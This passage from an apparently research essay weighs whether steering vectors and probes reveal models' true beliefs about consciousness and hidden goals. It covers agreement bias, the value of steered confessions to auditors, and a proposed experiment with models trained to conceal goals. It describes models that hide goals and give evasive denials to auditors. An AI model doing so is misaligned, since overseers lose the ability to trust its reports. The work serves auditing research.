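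In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) show that safety training can suppress such claims. They removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests from three small models and asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind various things have. The models' average rating of themselves rose from 2.17 to 4.77. The change extended beyond what the models said about themselves. They also attributed more mind to animals, technology and natural things such as the ocean, and expressed more belief in God and the supernatural.

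Kim and colleagues also steered with a "consciousness vector", the average difference between a model's activations when it affirms that it is conscious and when it denies it. Like the pair of replies about parents' concerns, this vector compares an admission with a denial.

| Average rating of mind in | Unsteered | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
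| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

With the vector added, the models gave roughly the same rating to a person, a chatbot and the ocean. If they had gained access to a fact about themselves, their rating of themselves should have moved more than the others. A push toward high ratings or a general belief that everything has a mind would explain this pattern better. Asking the steered models to rate something unrelated to minds, such as how durable a mountain is, would help distinguish these two explanations.

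Even if steering removes a trained denial, the answers that remain may not reflect self-knowledge. Almost everyone who wrote about their own experience in the training data was human and claimed to be conscious, so a model without the denial might just imitate them. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that models could be imitating human self-description without representing it as role-play. A model could likewise claim to have hidden goals because the training data contains stories about AI systems that do.

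The feature labels may also be misleading, because they describe the text a feature appears with, and the feature may have a different effect when researchers add it to a model. One of the six labels was "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". That label suggests that amplifying the feature should make the model pose as human and claim to be conscious, but the model denied being conscious. Berg and colleagues take this kind of result as evidence that the claims of consciousness are not role-play. It could equally mean that the feature doesn't do what its label suggests.

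The main figures also compare suppression with amplification, instead of comparing each with the unsteered model. The TruthfulQA results therefore don't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so. Berg and colleagues don't report a control that steers random features at the same strength, which would show how much any large change to the activations affects the answers.

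The last alternative explanation is agreement bias. "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" is a leading question, and the opening had already instructed the model to describe its present state without stepping outside it. The question wasn't enough by itself, since suppression produced no claims of consciousness after the other openings used as controls. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't make the model say yes to everything. But the opening and the question together could have suggested the answer. Berg and colleagues also gave the opening to seven unsteered models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and six of them reported experiences at least 96% of the time, so the opening is strongly suggestive even without a vector.

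A useful check would be to ask the reverse question, "Are you a system without any subjective experience?" The answer should change to no if the model believes it is conscious, but stay yes if the model is agreeing with the interviewer.

### Looking for the belief behind a denial

Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked reversed questions in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, but without steering. The July 2026 version covers Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model about sentience in itself, in language models generally and in humans, then used probes to estimate whether the model represented "yes" as the true answer.

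The probes would be useless here if they only predicted what the model was about to say. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby included training questions with known answers where the prompt forced the model to say yes or no regardless of the truth. They also included questions about dangerous knowledge that models tend to deny having, such as how to assemble a firearm.

The models said that humans are sentient and that they themselves are not, and the best probe agreed with both answers. When Qwen3-32B denied, as it had been trained to, that it knew about subjects such as fraud and cybersecurity, the same probe gave a probability close to 1 that the true answer was yes. This makes the result on sentience more convincing, because the probe could detect at least one kind of denial that went against what the model knew.

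Kaiser and Enderby also tried an opening like the one Berg and colleagues used. In Llama 3.1 70B, it raised the average probability of answering yes to questions about the model's own sentience from 0.22 to 0.45, but the probe's estimate rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. The opening changed the model's answers much more than its apparent beliefs. The result was less clear in GPT-OSS-20B, where the probability of answering yes rose from 0.09 to 0.16 and the probe's estimate rose from 0.15 to 0.27.

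This does not directly refute Berg and colleagues, who steered a different version of Llama. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that both results could be right if steering changes the model's belief. The steered model would then start to believe that it is sentient, rather than stop lying about it. That would be awkward for an auditor, because a steered model could honestly report a goal that it did not believe it had before it was steered.

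Researchers could test this by reading a probe while steering, but the steering vector may change the probe's score directly. If a probe computes w·h + b from an activation h, adding αv to that activation changes the score by α(w·v), whatever the model believes. Researchers would need to subtract this direct effect or remove the part of v that lies along w, and even then later layers may carry some of the effect forward.

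Two other probes were much less reliable. One used the average difference between questions whose true answer was yes and those whose true answer was no. When the prompt forced Qwen3-32B to say yes, this probe's estimate that the model believed itself sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.79. Many honesty vectors also come from average differences, so a vector built from answers to yes-or-no questions could easily make a model more likely to say yes.

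### What a steered admission is worth

Steering can make more models with hidden goals confess while making each confession less informative. As an invented example, suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and an auditor interviews 1,000 models. Without steering, 10% of the models with a hidden goal admit to having one, and 1% of the models without one also say they do. With steering, those rates rise to 80% and 40%.

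| Answer | From 100 models with a goal | From 900 clean models | Share from models with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, admits to a hidden goal | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Steered, admits to a hidden goal | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Steered, names one specific behavior | 40 | 9 | 82% |

Steering has made models with a goal eight times as likely to confess, but an admission now means only an 18% chance that the model has one, compared with 53% before. This is because the rate among clean models rose by a factor of 40. What counts is the ratio of the two rates:

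odds after the answer = odds before × (rate with a goal / rate without)

The odds start at 1 to 9. An unsteered admission multiplies them by 10 and a steered one by only 2.

In this example, steering makes denials more informative. Without steering, 981 models deny having a goal, and 90 of them (about 9%) have one. With steering, 560 deny it, and 20 of them (under 4%) have one. So a steering vector that produces many false admissions could still be useful for ruling models out, provided that models with goals confess at a high rate when steered.

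Specific admissions are stronger evidence, as the bottom row of the table shows. If 40% of steered models with a goal name one specific behavior they were trained to have, and only 1% of clean models name it, an admission has an 82% chance of being true. The rate for clean models is low because they have no particular reason to choose that behavior.

This figure assumes that the auditor chose the behavior beforehand. Suppose instead that each model with a goal has one of 14 possible behaviors, and that the auditor counts an admission to any of them. If models name their own behavior 40% of the time and each behavior they don't have 1% of the time, the 1,000 interviews produce 40 true admissions and 139 false ones. Only 22% of the admissions are true, so an auditor searching for an unknown goal needs a very low rate of false admissions for each behavior.

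The auditor's question can also name the specific behavior. If the auditor asks whether the model favors Russia, agreement bias could make far more than 1% of clean models answer yes, so a specific admission is strong evidence only when the details come from the model.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers would need at least three models to find out what a vector does. One could have a hidden goal of keeping users talking, another of favoring one company's products, and the third could have no hidden goal. All three should be trained in the same way to give evasive answers.

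The interviewer would ask each model questions that suggest it has a hidden goal, questions that suggest it has none, and neutral questions about what it tries to achieve. The interviewer would also make specific accusations, such as "You try to keep users talking." This accusation is true of one model and false of the others, so researchers could change whether it is true without changing its wording. False but harmless claims, such as the one about cookery books, would help researchers identify agreement bias. The explanations predict different results under steering.

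| The interviewer | If steering reveals beliefs | If it causes agreement bias | If it causes a readiness to confess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a hidden goal | Only models with a goal admit one | All admit one | All admit one |
| Suggests there is none | Only models with a goal admit one | None admits one | All admit one |
| Asks a neutral question | Only models with a goal describe it | Little change | All admit to some fault |
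| Makes a true accusation | The model accepts it | The model accepts it | The model accepts it |
| Makes a false accusation | The model rejects it | The model accepts it | The model accepts it or admits to something else |
| Makes a false but harmless claim | The model rejects it | The model accepts it | The model rejects it |

Researchers can't use true accusations to tell the explanations apart, because a high rate of correct admissions is compatible with each of them. Real results would probably be a mixture. To measure how much of the effect depends on having a goal, researchers could subtract the rise in admissions among clean models from the rise among models with a goal. With the invented rates above, this gives (80 − 10) − (40 − 1), or 31 percentage points.

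They would repeat the interviews without a vector, with the honesty vector and with several random vectors of the same length.

Xu (2026) argues in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* that comparing a steering vector with random vectors isn't enough. Xu built one vector for judging acts by rules and another for judging them by their effects on welfare. Each moved a model's scores on both frameworks in much the same way, because both vectors mostly represented a request to apply some ethical framework. A comparison with random vectors would not have revealed this. The experiment on goals should therefore also include a vector for agreement and a vector for confessing. If either produced the same answers as the honesty vector, there would be little reason to attribute the answers to honesty.

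*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy arises in training, includes further checks. It repeated its tests with the order of the options reversed to separate real changes in sycophancy from a greater tendency to choose "Agree". It also compared steering every token with steering only the prompt or only the answer, and used a judge to score the coherence of the text.

No study seems to have run this experiment. The closest is by Shi and colleagues, who put goals in the prompt instead of training them into the model. They found that steering with a random vector raised the share of Qwen3-14B's reasoning that mentioned its instructions from 7.5% to 12.5%.
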